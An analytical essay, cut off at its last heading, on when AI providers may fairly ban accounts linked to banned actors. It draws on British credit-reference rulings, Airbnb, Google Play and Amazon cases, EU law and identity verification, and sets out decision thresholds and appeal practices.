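Credit reference agencies collect records of debts and court judgments and supply them to lenders. The Data Protection Tribunal's *CCN Systems Limited v The Data Protection Registrar* (1991) describes how CCN, one of the largest agencies, answered lenders' enquiries. The lender sent the applicant's name and addresses, but CCN used the name only to help find the right address. It then returned the judgments, bankruptcies and missed payments of everyone recorded there, regardless of their name or when they had lived there. For some lenders, CCN's computer turned the records into a score and returned only "accept", "reject" or "second opinion needed", so the lender's staff never saw whose debts had counted.

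In 1985, an accountant whom the tribunal calls Simon Jones sold his house to a Mr Watson. Three years later, a building society refused Jones a cheque guarantee card. His credit file contained a 1987 court judgment against Watson, although the two men had lived in the house at different times. CCN, the credit reference agency, wouldn't remove the entry, because the judgment was real, but it added a note saying that the judgment didn't refer to Jones. The next search on Jones could still have turned up the same judgment, and any new judgment against Watson would have appeared without a note. CCN disputed some details of the case but accepted that such cases occurred.

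The industry defended the practice on statistical grounds, with CCN's witnesses saying that other people's records at an address helped predict whether an applicant would repay, even if nobody could explain why. One lender suggested that in households with bad debts, a person with a clean record sometimes borrows for the others. Other witnesses said that address searches caught fraudsters who changed an initial or the spelling of a surname. The industry argued that without these records, lenders would suffer more defaults or refuse more people who would have repaid.

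The Data Protection Tribunal accepted that the records had predictive value but still found the practice unfair. It reasoned that a stranger's debts could be "relevant" in one sense, because they put the applicant in a group with more defaults, but irrelevant in another, because they had nothing to do with the applicant. The law required agencies to process personal data fairly, and the tribunal gave most weight to the applicant's interests. It also rejected CCN's argument that it was a mere "conduit pipe" and that any unfairness lay in how lenders used the information.

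One bank manager told the tribunal that his bank used other people's records to assess new applicants but not existing customers seeking personal loans, because it already knew enough about those customers. For new applicants, the records were an easy substitute for evidence about the applicants themselves. An AI provider is in a similar position when a new account with no history shares an address with a banned one.

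### From shared addresses to joint accounts

The regulator wanted to stop agencies from supplying any financial information about other people at an address. The Data Protection Tribunal chose a narrower rule, which it set out in most detail in *Infolink Limited v The Data Protection Registrar*, a case about a rival agency. From 31 July 1993, Infolink could supply another person's records only if that person had lived at the address at the same time as the applicant. Infolink also needed reasonable grounds to believe that the two were the same person or members of one family in a single household. If their surnames differed, these grounds had to come from information the agency had before the search. Infolink could not supply a relative's records under this rule if there was evidence that the two had no financial connection.

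The condition about time would have cleared Jones, and a similar one at an AI provider would protect a start-up that moves into a banned firm's old office.

The tribunal's order also separates two easily confused questions. The first is whether two records describe one person under different names. If they describe different people, the second is whether there is a good reason to judge one by the other. An AI provider that bans an account because it "shares signals" with another may not have answered either question.

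The family rule had weaker support. Research by the Policy Studies Institute, which the regulator and the industry funded jointly, found a link between the repayment records of husbands and wives. It found a much weaker link, if any, between other members of a household. The Data Protection Tribunal still allowed agencies to use relatives' records, because it thought most people would consider this fair. A parent could lose credit because of an adult son's repayment record.

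Just before the rules took effect, Bibby's *Guilt by association in credit records* described some problems they would leave. Two unrelated tenants with the same surname could look like one household, so Jane Smith's debts might damage the credit of a John Smith in the flat below. The remedy was a "notice of dissociation", a letter telling the agency that the two people had no financial connection. The agency then had to stop supplying one person's records in searches on the other. Agencies worried that people would use these notices for fraud and said they would check that each one was genuine.

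Equifax, another agency, had tried a defence that AI providers might also use. According to *Equifax Europe Ltd v Data Protection Registrar*, it relied on an exemption that applied where enforcing the law would be likely to hinder the prevention or detection of crime. Equifax was still included in the new system, as Bibby lists it among the four agencies to which people could send notices of dissociation.

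It took another decade for the industry to drop the family rule. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2003), Lord Higgins called it a disgrace that agencies still weren't complying five years after Parliament had passed a new data protection law. The change came at the end of 2004. *Marred by poor credit histories?* (Stevens, 2005) explained that lenders would now see information about someone else only if that person and the applicant had a financial link, such as a joint account or a joint application for credit. Stevens worked for Experian, a credit reference agency, so she was describing her own industry's reform. Agencies still apply the principle. TransUnion's *Financial Connections* says that living with someone doesn't create a connection, and that people can have an old connection removed by raising a dispute.

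British credit files first linked a person to anyone at the same address, then only to relatives in the same household, and later only to people with whom they had chosen to share finances. Each change replaced a coincidental link with better evidence of a relationship. For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent to a joint account might be an administrator who controls both customers' accounts, or a contract that covers both.

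The comparison with lending is limited because a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay, while an AI provider usually wants to know whether someone it has already banned is back. People rarely hide a joint account from their bank to commit fraud, but the operator of a distillation campaign has a strong reason to hide that two accounts are related. A provider that waited for signed evidence of a connection would catch few such operators.

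### Airbnb and the friends of banned users

Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, bans people for their relationships with others. Its *Circumvention Policy* forbids users to help a banned person use the service, for example by booking for them or travelling with them. Airbnb may also remove a user's account before this happens if it considers it "highly likely" that the user will help.

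Airbnb describes such bans as a necessary safety precaution. In its best example, from Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are ‘Closely Associated’ With Already-Banned Users*, the company removes a guest after a serious safety incident and cancels the guest's future bookings. A second account then makes exactly the same booking with the same card, and Airbnb removes that account too. This is hard to object to, because two strangers would almost never book the same home and dates with the same card. The match suggests that the guest has returned or that somebody is helping.

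The other cases in the article are less convincing. Amanda, a user with no criminal record, paid with her boyfriend's card for a trip to a cheerleading competition. Airbnb banned her for being closely associated with a banned person and rejected her appeal two days later. Her boyfriend had a criminal record for what she called a white-collar charge. After Vice asked about the case, Airbnb invited the boyfriend to appeal and said it would reinstate Amanda if he succeeded. If he failed, she would stay banned, whatever she could show about her own behaviour.

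Vice also reported on Kristin Turner, a nurse who had bought a home in Austin, Texas, partly to rent it out. In 2022, her mother and her mother's partner, Carl, needed somewhere to live. Turner opened an Airbnb account in Carl's name, but Airbnb rejected him because of convictions for theft and drug possession. She then decided to book a place herself and stay there with her mother. Airbnb banned her in October, and all the bookings for her own home disappeared.

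Airbnb wouldn't tell Turner whom she was associated with, only that it had considered factors such as her location and email address. She asked for an appeal, complained to a consumer organization, sent a formal demand letter and asked for arbitration, but Airbnb refused to change its decision. When Vice asked about the case, the company reinstated her without having received any new information, saying that her association with Carl was "not close enough" to justify a ban.

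Airbnb had some reason to be suspicious, because Turner had opened Carl's account and planned to make a booking for his partner soon after the company rejected him. But Airbnb's reversal suggests that the facts it already had didn't justify removing her. Its earlier reviewers either hadn't looked at those facts closely or had applied a stricter rule.

It's hard to appeal a ban by association without knowing who the other person is. In *Urgent*, a 2024 post on Airbnb's forum, Sofia1359 said her husband was about to lose his account because of an association with somebody the notice didn't name. She said he had one appeal and didn't know which connection to disprove. Nobody seems to have verified the post, but Turner faced the same difficulty.

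### Google Play and former employees

Google applies a broader rule to Play store developers. Its *Enforcement Process* says that when Google terminates a developer's account, it also permanently suspends any related developer accounts and will terminate any new ones the developer opens. Grounds for termination include malware and fraud. Without this rule, someone who distributes malware could publish it again from a second account the same day, and Google would act only after users had been harmed. The page doesn't define "related".

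*Google temporarily banned an app developer's personal account* (2022) describes a ban by association at Raya Games, a British company. One of its developers left in March 2019 and lost most of his access to the company's Play account. In December 2021, Google terminated the former developer's personal account for policy violations. Less than two months later, it terminated the company's account, and then the main developer's personal account and a secondary account that the company used. Google rejected the company's appeals. It reviewed the case again and restored all the accounts within eight hours of a complaint on Reddit.

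This version of events comes mostly from Raya Games. The former developer was apparently still connected to the company's Play account and advising on one app, so the link between him and the company may have been accurate. But it didn't show that the company had helped with his violations, and it showed even less about the main developer's personal account. The ban seems to have spread from one account to the next, as in the chains of links described earlier.

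Freelancers are especially exposed to bans by association because they work in many clients' accounts. In *account is terminated for unknow reason*, an unverified post on Google's support forum, a game developer says he lost his account when he tried to publish a test version of a game. He says he had freelanced for six years and had checked his clients' accounts, but none had been terminated. Google attributed the termination to violations by "this or associated, previously-terminated" accounts. The developer couldn't tell from this wording whether Google thought he had broken a rule himself or knew somebody who had.

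### Amazon and card payments

Amazon's policies let a business hold more than one seller account if it has a legitimate reason, but Amazon may deactivate all of them if one is no longer in good standing. Without this rule, a seller who lost an account for selling fakes could keep selling them through another. The rule is easy to justify when the business has declared all the accounts itself, but a seller whom Amazon has linked to a stranger's account has a much stronger complaint.

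German regulators have improved sellers' chances of finding out why they lost an account. Amazon's terms once let it terminate or block a seller immediately without giving a reason. In 2019, after an investigation by the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, Amazon agreed to give 30 days' notice of ordinary terminations and to state its reasons for blocking an account or closing it immediately. This helps a wrongly linked seller only if the reasons are specific enough for the seller to dispute them.

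Online shops also refuse orders by association. Their fraud software may reject an order because somebody else used the same delivery address or device in an earlier fraud. Retailers call the refusal of a legitimate order a false decline. The customer can often use another card or another shop, so a false decline usually does less harm than losing an account. But shops and lenders may share fraud records, and then one mistake can lead several companies to refuse the same person. The Data Protection Tribunal described an early example of shared records in the CCN case. Lenders in a fraud-prevention scheme pooled the names of people they had identified as fraudulent, and a search could return a report about anyone who had lived at the applicant's address.

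### The case for association rules

Banned actors come back, as the operator of the platform for virologists described earlier did when it returned to Claude within days of a ban. If a provider treats each new account as unconnected to earlier ones until it breaks a rule, the operator gets a fresh start each time, and the delay harms other people. In Airbnb's example, the person harmed would be a host who unknowingly lets a dangerous guest into their home.

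It can therefore be reasonable to act on a link that is probably wrong, if missing a correct one would do enough harm. Let p be the chance that a linked account belongs to the banned actor. Let H be the harm if the provider leaves the actor's account open, and C the harm to an innocent customer who loses access. A ban does less expected harm than leaving the account open when

pH > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

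p > C / (C + H)

If the two harms are equal, the provider should ban only when the link is more likely right than wrong. If H is nine times C, a 10% chance that the link is right is enough to justify a ban. If somebody might use the model to make a biological weapon, H could be so large that even a very weak link would justify cutting off access while the provider investigates.

The same formula gives much less support for banning an account over a weak link to a distillation campaign. In the Moonshot episode, the average account carried fewer than six requests a day. Leaving one such account open would give the laboratory only a few more answers, while an innocent business could lose its product if it were banned. This assumes that the operator can't move much more work to the surviving accounts. If it can, as when Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool, one missed account could do more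 harm than its past traffic suggests. Capping a doubtful account's usage would reduce that risk without closing the account.

Providers also have a good reason to keep their evidence secret. An actor who learns that a payment card led to the ban will use a different one next time. If a provider sent detailed explanations to thousands of banned accounts, some of their owners would learn how to return, and the provider can't send explanations only to the innocent.

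### The case against them

Under the formula, an innocent customer's loss is acceptable if others gain enough. CCN made much the same argument to the Data Protection Tribunal, saying that fairness to the applicant had to be balanced against the interests of lenders and other borrowers. The tribunal considered those interests when deciding how far its order should go, but it did not accept that they made the practice fair.

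An association rule can punish someone whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Airbnb never claimed that Amanda had harmed a host. Better evidence about who she was wouldn't have helped her, because her relationship with her boyfriend was real. The ban could end only if his appeal succeeded or she showed that they weren't close.

A customer also can't disprove a link to an unnamed person. The freelance game developer could check his former clients, but Google might have linked him to a colleague, a previous owner of his laptop or a stranger on the same network. He would have had to prove that he had no connection with any banned developer.

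Naming the other customer could expose that customer's private information. CCN sent Jones the court judgment against Watson, so the false link that left Jones without a card also revealed Watson's debts to him. An AI provider that told the dental firm whom it had banned could likewise reveal a false accusation against the contract firm. But a provider can tell a customer that it believes the account has the same owner as a banned one without naming that owner or saying which card or address led it there. This would help an attacker less than revealing the card or address would, because the attacker already knows who owns the accounts.

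Turner, Raya Games and Belo, the Argentine company whose Claude accounts Anthropic restored in April, all got their access back after someone took the case to the press or social media. These cases show that a company can reject an appeal and then quickly reverse itself when it looks again, in Turner's case without any new evidence. They can't show how often companies make mistakes.

I find association rules easiest to defend when the association is evidence of who is behind an account, as with the identical booking on the same card. They are much harder to defend when the company knows it is dealing with two different people and has no sign that one is acting for the other.

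### Which laws apply to an AI API?

A wrongly banned customer's rights depend on where the customer is, whether the customer is a person or a company, and what kind of service the provider offers.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Does it cover a ban from an AI API? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 (reasons) | individuals and businesses | perhaps, if the service stores the customer's data |
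| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 (complaints and outside disputes) | individuals and businesses | usually not |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | individuals only | yes, if the decision was fully automated and had a serious effect |
| EU platform-to-business regulation | businesses that sell to consumers through a platform | usually not |
| Contract terms in the United States | whoever signed the contract | yes, but the provider usually writes the terms |

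### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give a customer in the EU "clear and specific" reasons when it suspends or closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. The service must give the facts behind the decision, say whether it used automated means, and explain how the customer can challenge the decision. A service that cites only "signals" would struggle to meet this standard.

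A hosting service stores information at a customer's request. A basic API request seems to fall outside this definition, because the provider processes text and sends back an answer. It may keep a copy for a while to check for abuse, but for its own purposes. A provider that lets customers upload files and keeps them for later requests looks much more like a host. The dental start-up might therefore have a right to reasons if it stored its documents with the provider, but not if it sent them anew each time.

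Even then, Article 17 might not cover a false link. It applies when a company acts because information that the customer provided is illegal or breaks its terms. A provider that closes the start-up's account because of a shared address might argue that it acted on a connection between accounts, not on anything the start-up provided. The start-up could reply that the provider had in effect accused it of breaking the terms by hiding its identity. The DSA doesn't mention AI APIs, so both readings seem possible.

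Articles 20 and 21 give users more help but apply to fewer services. Article 20 requires companies to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and bars them from deciding complaints by automation alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, though these bodies' decisions aren't binding. Both articles cover only online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' information to the public. An ordinary API isn't a platform because it returns its answer only to the customer who asked. A public gallery or app store run by the same provider might be one.

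As a result, a customer banned from a provider's content-publishing feature might have access to an outside dispute body, while a company that loses its API keys with the same provider might not even have a right to reasons under the DSA.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

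The right in Article 22 doesn't depend on the kind of service, so it can apply to an API. A freelance developer who loses her income along with her API account would have a good argument that the ban affects her significantly, while a student who used the model twice would have a weaker one. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so if the dental start-up is a limited company, it can't use Article 22 to challenge the ban. Its founder could still ask what personal data the provider holds about her, and the answer might show that the provider had linked her card or home address to another account.

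Whether a company must explain a ban can depend on what counts as human involvement in the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that this review was more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated and ordered Uber to explain them. It also required Ola to give drivers information about automated processing that included a fraud-probability score.

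These rulings matter for bans like Belo's, where Anthropic's notice said staff had reviewed and validated the signals. Belo is an Argentine company and couldn't have used Article 22. But if a freelancer in Amsterdam received the same notice, a court could ask what the reviewers saw, whether they understood it and whether they had the authority to decide differently. A reviewer who sees only a high score and the words "linked to banned account" may add very little to the automated decision.

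Buying scores from another company may also not relieve a provider of responsibility. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The British tribunal had rejected CCN's "conduit pipe" argument for similar reasons 32 years earlier. If an AI provider bans people largely because of a fraud company's score, the fraud company may have duties to them too.

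### Business customers in the EU

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation protects companies that depend on online platforms. A platform must give a business its reasons when it restricts or suspends the account. It must also give reasons 30 days before closing an account, with exceptions such as for repeated violations. Larger platforms must have an internal complaints process.

The regulation covers services that help businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as Amazon's marketplace and Google Play. An EU company in Raya Games' position could therefore use it. The dental start-up probably couldn't, because it buys a model from the provider and finds its own customers. An AI company that runs a consumer app store may have these duties towards the developers in its store but not towards companies that only buy API access.

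In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, with a transition period for some parts, because it considers that newer laws cover many of the same issues. Repeal would make little difference to most API customers, since the regulation doesn't cover them. An incorporated business in the EU can therefore have fewer rights after a false link than a freelancer who uses the same model for the same work, and may have to rely on its contract.

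### Contracts in the United States

In the United States, no general law requires an AI provider to explain a ban, so what a customer can demand depends largely on the contract. Terms for online services commonly let the company suspend an account when it believes the customer has broken a rule, and they limit how much the company must pay if it was wrong. A customer could argue that the provider acted in bad faith or ignored its own procedure. But it would be hard to win a lawsuit over an honest mistake if the terms let the provider act on a reasonable belief.

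Large businesses can sometimes negotiate better terms, such as notice before a suspension or a named person to call, but a five-person start-up usually has to accept the standard terms. Laws against unfair and deceptive practices give individuals some extra protection, though they don't give everyone who loses an account a right to know why. They might help if a provider advertised an appeal process that didn't exist.

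Credit is again an exception. American lenders that turn down an application must generally give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whereas a company that loses access to an AI model may never learn why.

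## What can a provider do before it acts against a whole cluster?

The law leaves most of these decisions to providers, so each must decide how sure it has to be before it penalizes a customer. The formula for association rules is a good starting point, but it includes all the harm an actor could do with an account, and a ban seldom prevents all of that harm. In Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026), the founder of a Russian company says that an employee who lost a Claude account registered a new one.

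Let B be the harm that a penalty actually prevents if the account belongs to the violating actor. If C is still the harm to an innocent customer and p the chance that the account is the actor's, the condition for a penalty becomes

p > C / (B + C)

If C is nine times B, p must exceed 90%. When an actor can replace a banned account within minutes, B is small, so a ban needs stronger evidence.

A provider may underestimate C because the customer bears most of it. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, notes that Anthropic's suspension clause leaves the resulting losses with the customer. A start-up that pays $500 a month for a model might lose $20,000 of business during a week without it, and a provider that counted only its own lost revenue would miss nearly all of that loss. But a wrong suspension can also lose the provider business. When Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts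 in April, Belo's chief technology officer said the company would move its software development to OpenAI's Codex if the problem wasn't solved soon, according to Mint.

### One decision for each account

Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 accounts, and 90% of them belong to the violating actor. If the provider bans the whole cluster, 100 innocent customers lose access. If banning an innocent customer does nine times as much harm (C) as banning a violating account prevents (B), the ban prevents 900B of harm and does 100 × 9B, which is also 900B, so it has no net benefit.

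The 90% is an average, and it can hide large differences. Suppose 800 of the accounts carry metadata that points to a laboratory, which gives each a 99% chance of belonging to the actor. The other 200 are in the cluster only because they share an office address with one of the 800, and each has a 54% chance:

| What the provider bans | Actor's accounts | Innocent customers | Harm prevented minus harm done |
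|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 accounts | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Only the 800 with metadata | 792 | 8 | 720B |

The narrower ban leaves 108 of the actor's accounts open. If the actor could move all its work to them, the ban would prevent much less than the table suggests, so the provider would have to limit the remaining 200 accounts at the same time. In practice, the provider won't know these probabilities exactly, but it can still see that it should treat a shared office address differently from a trail to a named researcher.

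### Measures short of a ban

A provider has several measures to choose from. In order of severity:

| Measure | Cost to an innocent customer | Effect on the violating actor |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the account | some privacy | none at first |
| Rate limit | slower service, mainly for heavy or growing users | small if the actor spreads work thinly |
| Step-up check | time, an identity document and the risk of failing | needs a willing person for each account |
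| Limit on sensitive capabilities | some models or features | may lose what the campaign was after |
| Suspension of one key or user | one program or person stops | loses one route |
| Suspension of the organization | everyone stops | loses every route through that customer |

A provider should be more certain that a customer is guilty before it takes a harsh measure if a milder one is available. Suppose a ban prevents 100 units of harm if the customer is guilty and causes 900 if the customer is innocent, while a rate limit prevents 50 and causes 5. If the ban were the only option, it would be justified when the probability of guilt is above 90%. The rate limit is justified above about 9%. Compared with the rate limit, the ban prevents only 50 more units of harm if the customer is guilty and causes 895 more if the customer is innocent, so the provider should prefer it only above 895/(895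 + 50), or about 95%.

Watching an account lets the harm continue, but the provider may learn a lot. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to the model's launch.

An ordinary rate limit barely affects a campaign that sends six requests a day from each account, but it can block a legitimate shop on its busiest day. The provider could instead cap each suspect account slightly above its recent usage. A business with steady traffic wouldn't notice, and a malicious actor couldn't move much work from banned accounts to the remaining ones. The cap could still restrict a fast-growing start-up. A single cap for the whole cluster would be worse, because one laboratory could use up the allowance that unrelated customers depend on.

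The provider can also withhold its newest model or most sensitive features and leave other access in place. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that the company may require verification for certain models, and that customers who fail keep their existing access. Such limits can also be broad. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all customers to comply with US export restrictions, and restored them only after the restrictions ended. Businesses that had built products on those models lost access even though nobody suspected them of anything.

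If a key is stolen or a single employee breaks the rules, the provider can suspend only that key or user, and end-user identifiers let it act even more narrowly. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let a customer and its users use the service only if they comply with Anthropic's policies. One user's violation may therefore give Anthropic grounds to act against the whole customer, but it can still stop only that user.

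Anthropic also has a way to pause an organization without treating its members as violators. A member whose own account is in good standing sees which organization is on hold and can click a button to request a review. A freelancer who works in three clients' organizations therefore need not be banned because one client is.

The harm to an innocent customer also depends on how long a suspension lasts. Suppose a business loses 9B from a month without access, and the loss grows evenly with time. It then loses 0.3B from a one-day suspension. If the shorter suspension prevents the same harm, the threshold falls from 90% to about 23%. A provider facing an urgent danger can therefore suspend an account on much weaker evidence if someone reviews the case within a day. Letting customers retrieve their work also reduces the harm. Anthropic allows banned users on its Free, Pro and Max plans to export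 their data, though it may limit what they can export depending on the violation.

### Testing the links before enforcement

An investigator can check how much a case depends on a link by assessing each account without it. Suppose a cluster contains one account that asked a model to reconstruct its reasoning 40,000 times and another that used it to write a restaurant's menus. Without the link, the provider still has a case against the first account but not the second.

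A provider can't wait for every account to break a rule, because a banned actor's new account may look harmless at first. But if an account has broken no rule, the provider should require stronger evidence of who owns it, such as the banned person's passport rather than a shared client library.

The investigator should also test any innocent cause that could explain all the shared signals, and shouldn't clear accounts based on an explanation that can't be tested. If 300 accounts belong to a programming class, for example, their traffic should drop when term ends.

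Human review helps only if the reviewer can see how the accounts are linked. Anthropic told Belo, in a notice that NDTV reproduced, that its team had reviewed the signals, but it later reversed the ban. A reviewer who sees only a list of signals may confirm that each is accurate without noticing that they connect strangers. The file should show every link between the account and the known violator, how many other customers share each signal, and when each account used it. With that file, a reviewer in the earlier example would see that only a family card and a laboratory connection linked the student's classmate to the banned contract firm.

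Before a new rule takes effect, the provider can run it on last month's records and list the accounts it would have banned. Suppose the list contains 5,000 accounts, and reviewers check a random 300 without finding an innocent customer. If 1% of the listed accounts were innocent, a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The provider can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 50 accounts on the list are innocent. A trial on old records causes no delay during an attack, but it can't show how attackers would respond to the rule.

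A provider can settle some cases within hours by contacting the organization's administrator, and it can limit the accounts' usage while it waits for a reply. A university's administrator might find the hijacked laptop behind a burst of requests, or explain that two accounts belong to separate laboratories. The administrators at the agricultural company described earlier reportedly received no warning. But some administrators are involved in the violation. If Anthropic had warned the payments company Ant about its employees' Singapore accounts, for example, Ant would mostly have learned that Anthropic had noticed them.

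### What an identity document proves

A step-up check is extra proof that a provider demands only from accounts it suspects. Identity checks often serve this purpose, but providers use them for other reasons too. Anthropic introduced them in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Persona, an outside company, runs the checks. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it may ask for verification when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks, so a request doesn't necessarily mean that it suspects the user.

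The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital IDs. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. A user whose photo is blurred can try again.

A selfie that matches a passport is good evidence of who is in front of the camera, but it doesn't show who holds the API keys, pays the bills or gives that person instructions. In *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says an organization passed verification after a newly added owner showed a Canadian passport. The new owner may have been legitimate, but the passport couldn't show who had run the organization until then.

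OpenAI's separate check on businesses comes closer to showing who controls an account. It can include registration records, a tax number and proof that the person has authority to act for the business. It doesn't show who uses each key, but it would help the dental and contract start-ups show that they are different companies.

Providers can also limit how many accounts one person may verify. When OpenAI began verifying organizations in April 2025, each ID document could verify one organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now says that an individual can verify only one account or organization, and that further attempts may lead to blocked access. An operator with thousands of accounts would need thousands of people to verify them. But the rule hurts a consultant who keeps an account for each client. In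 *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another forum thread, a user says he verified his personal account and then couldn't verify his business, which needed the newer models more.

Passing or failing a check is evidence about an account, and it can be weighed like any other signal. Suppose a provider checks 700 accounts that share a banned actor's address, of which 600 belong to the actor and 100 to innocent customers. Suppose 30% of the actor's accounts and 90% of the innocent customers pass:

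| Result | Actor's accounts | Innocent customers | Chance that an account is the actor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Passed | 180 | 90 | 67% |
| Failed or refused | 420 | 10 | 98% |

Passing the check doesn't completely clear a customer, and failing it is strong evidence only because few innocent customers fail. If 60% of innocent customers from some country failed, perhaps because the provider rejected their documents, a failure would raise the probability only from 86% to about 88%.

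### Suspensions after Russian passports

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had suspended them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days before the suspension. Users in Armenia and Georgia reported similar problems.

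One user published a notice that cited "signals" associated with the account and said staff had reviewed them. The notice doesn't mention a passport, and its explanation is almost the same as the one Belo received. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the notice is authentic or that nationality alone caused the suspensions. Anthropic hadn't commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report.

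Other reports make it less likely that there is a simple ban on Russian documents. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that some users passed with Russian driving licences, and Kommersant found people who had passed and kept their access. But a driving licence doesn't establish citizenship, so these cases don't exclude a rule based on passports.

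Some of the suspended users may also have broken Anthropic's regional rules. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reports that one of them was apparently in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The outlet says checks usually follow suspicious activity, although Anthropic selects some users at random. If the company was already investigating these accounts, it might have suspended them whatever document they showed. This explanation is less plausible for the man in New Zealand, unless something else about his account looked suspicious.

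Anthropic could find out from its own records whether passports affected who lost access. It would compare Russian passport holders in supported countries with other customers whose accounts had raised the same suspicions before the check. If both groups lost access equally often, the passport probably wasn't the cause.

Anthropic's written policy concerns where people are and who controls their organizations. A revised version took effect on 12 November. According to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), the revised policy excludes organizations that are registered or headquartered in an unsupported country, or controlled by people or companies from such countries. It applies to their staff wherever they work. *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), from the small Russian technology site The Geek, describes the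 text as a clarification of rules from 2025 and says that citizenship alone is not grounds for a ban.

A passport is therefore a poor way to apply this policy, because millions of unconnected people hold passports from the same country. A Russian engineer at an independent firm in New Zealand has the same kind of passport as one whose employer is in Moscow. The passport might matter if its holder owns the company that uses the account.

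The only figures come from Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI, a Russian AI company. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports his estimates that about nine in ten active accounts of Russian users had faced restrictions, and that fewer than 5% of the users Anthropic asked to verify their identity had passed. The "nine in ten" includes accounts that only received a verification request, so the headline of UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* overstates it. UA.News reports that the estimate draws on market participants, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers, and that Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. If the 5% is even roughly right, failing the check is hardly evidence that a Russian user belongs to any particular campaign.

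### An appeal that corrects the link

A provider can tell a customer that it suspects common ownership, which dates are in question and whether the customer's own requests broke a rule. It can also ask questions without revealing its evidence. For example, the appeal form could ask the dental start-up where its staff worked, who held its keys and what public code it had used. The start-up could then mention the shared office and the sample code without knowing that they mattered, and the provider could check both.

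Current procedures leave less room for this. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions to its identity process. When a verification fails, OpenAI won't override the result manually or give further details about the decision, although some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic's users must log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

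Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal and have the authority to look for new evidence. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours, or about 75 people working full-time for half a year. An appeal that disputes a link could easily take an hour. The provider could send those appeals to a small specialist team and leave the rest to general reviewers, but only if it records which bans depended on a link.

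If the appeal succeeds, the provider has to correct the link as well as reopen the account. Otherwise, the same rule may connect the same two customers again the following week. The provider should record that the two accounts have different owners, rebuild the cluster without the link and review every account that was in it only because of that link. If the contract founder's brother shows that he and his sister are different people, the provider should also restore his classmate's account, even if the classmate never appealed.

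A reversal doesn't always mean that the link was wrong. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a user who says he got his account back about three hours after appealing. He also says he was using Claude from Russia, which Anthropic's policy doesn't allow. The reviewer may not have known this or may have decided on other grounds. Anthropic refunded $78.97 for the rest of his subscription, so he had to buy a new one for $100. He received no reason and no assurance that he wouldn't be banned again.

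The provider should record why it reversed each ban. If it made a mistake about ownership, it should prevent the old evidence from triggering another ban. If it gave a violator another chance, it should keep the link. It should also reopen a corrected case when new, independent evidence appears, since some attackers will win appeals by lying.

### Correcting what other companies received

After Anthropic corrects a false link, the link can remain in other companies' systems through technical indicators that Anthropic has shared. A provider that shares indicators needs a list of everyone who received each one, so that it can tell them about a mistake. The recipients would then have to reconsider any ban based on that indicator.

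Each indicator should also include the name of the company that first reported it. Suppose a cloud company starts with even odds that an account belongs to an attacker. A provider then reports the account, and such reports are right 90% of the time, so the odds rise to 9 to 1. The cloud company then receives the same report through a second laboratory. If it treats the two reports as independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%, although it has learned nothing new. If the indicator included the original source, the cloud company could see that both reports came from the same company.

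When a provider shares an indicator with other companies, it should state exactly what it observed and when. "This address carried campaign traffic on 3 July" remains true even if an innocent business later takes over the address, whereas "This address belongs to Moonshot" would encourage other companies to ban that business. Adding an expiry date would limit the damage if a correction never arrives.

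### Can attackers imitate innocent customers?

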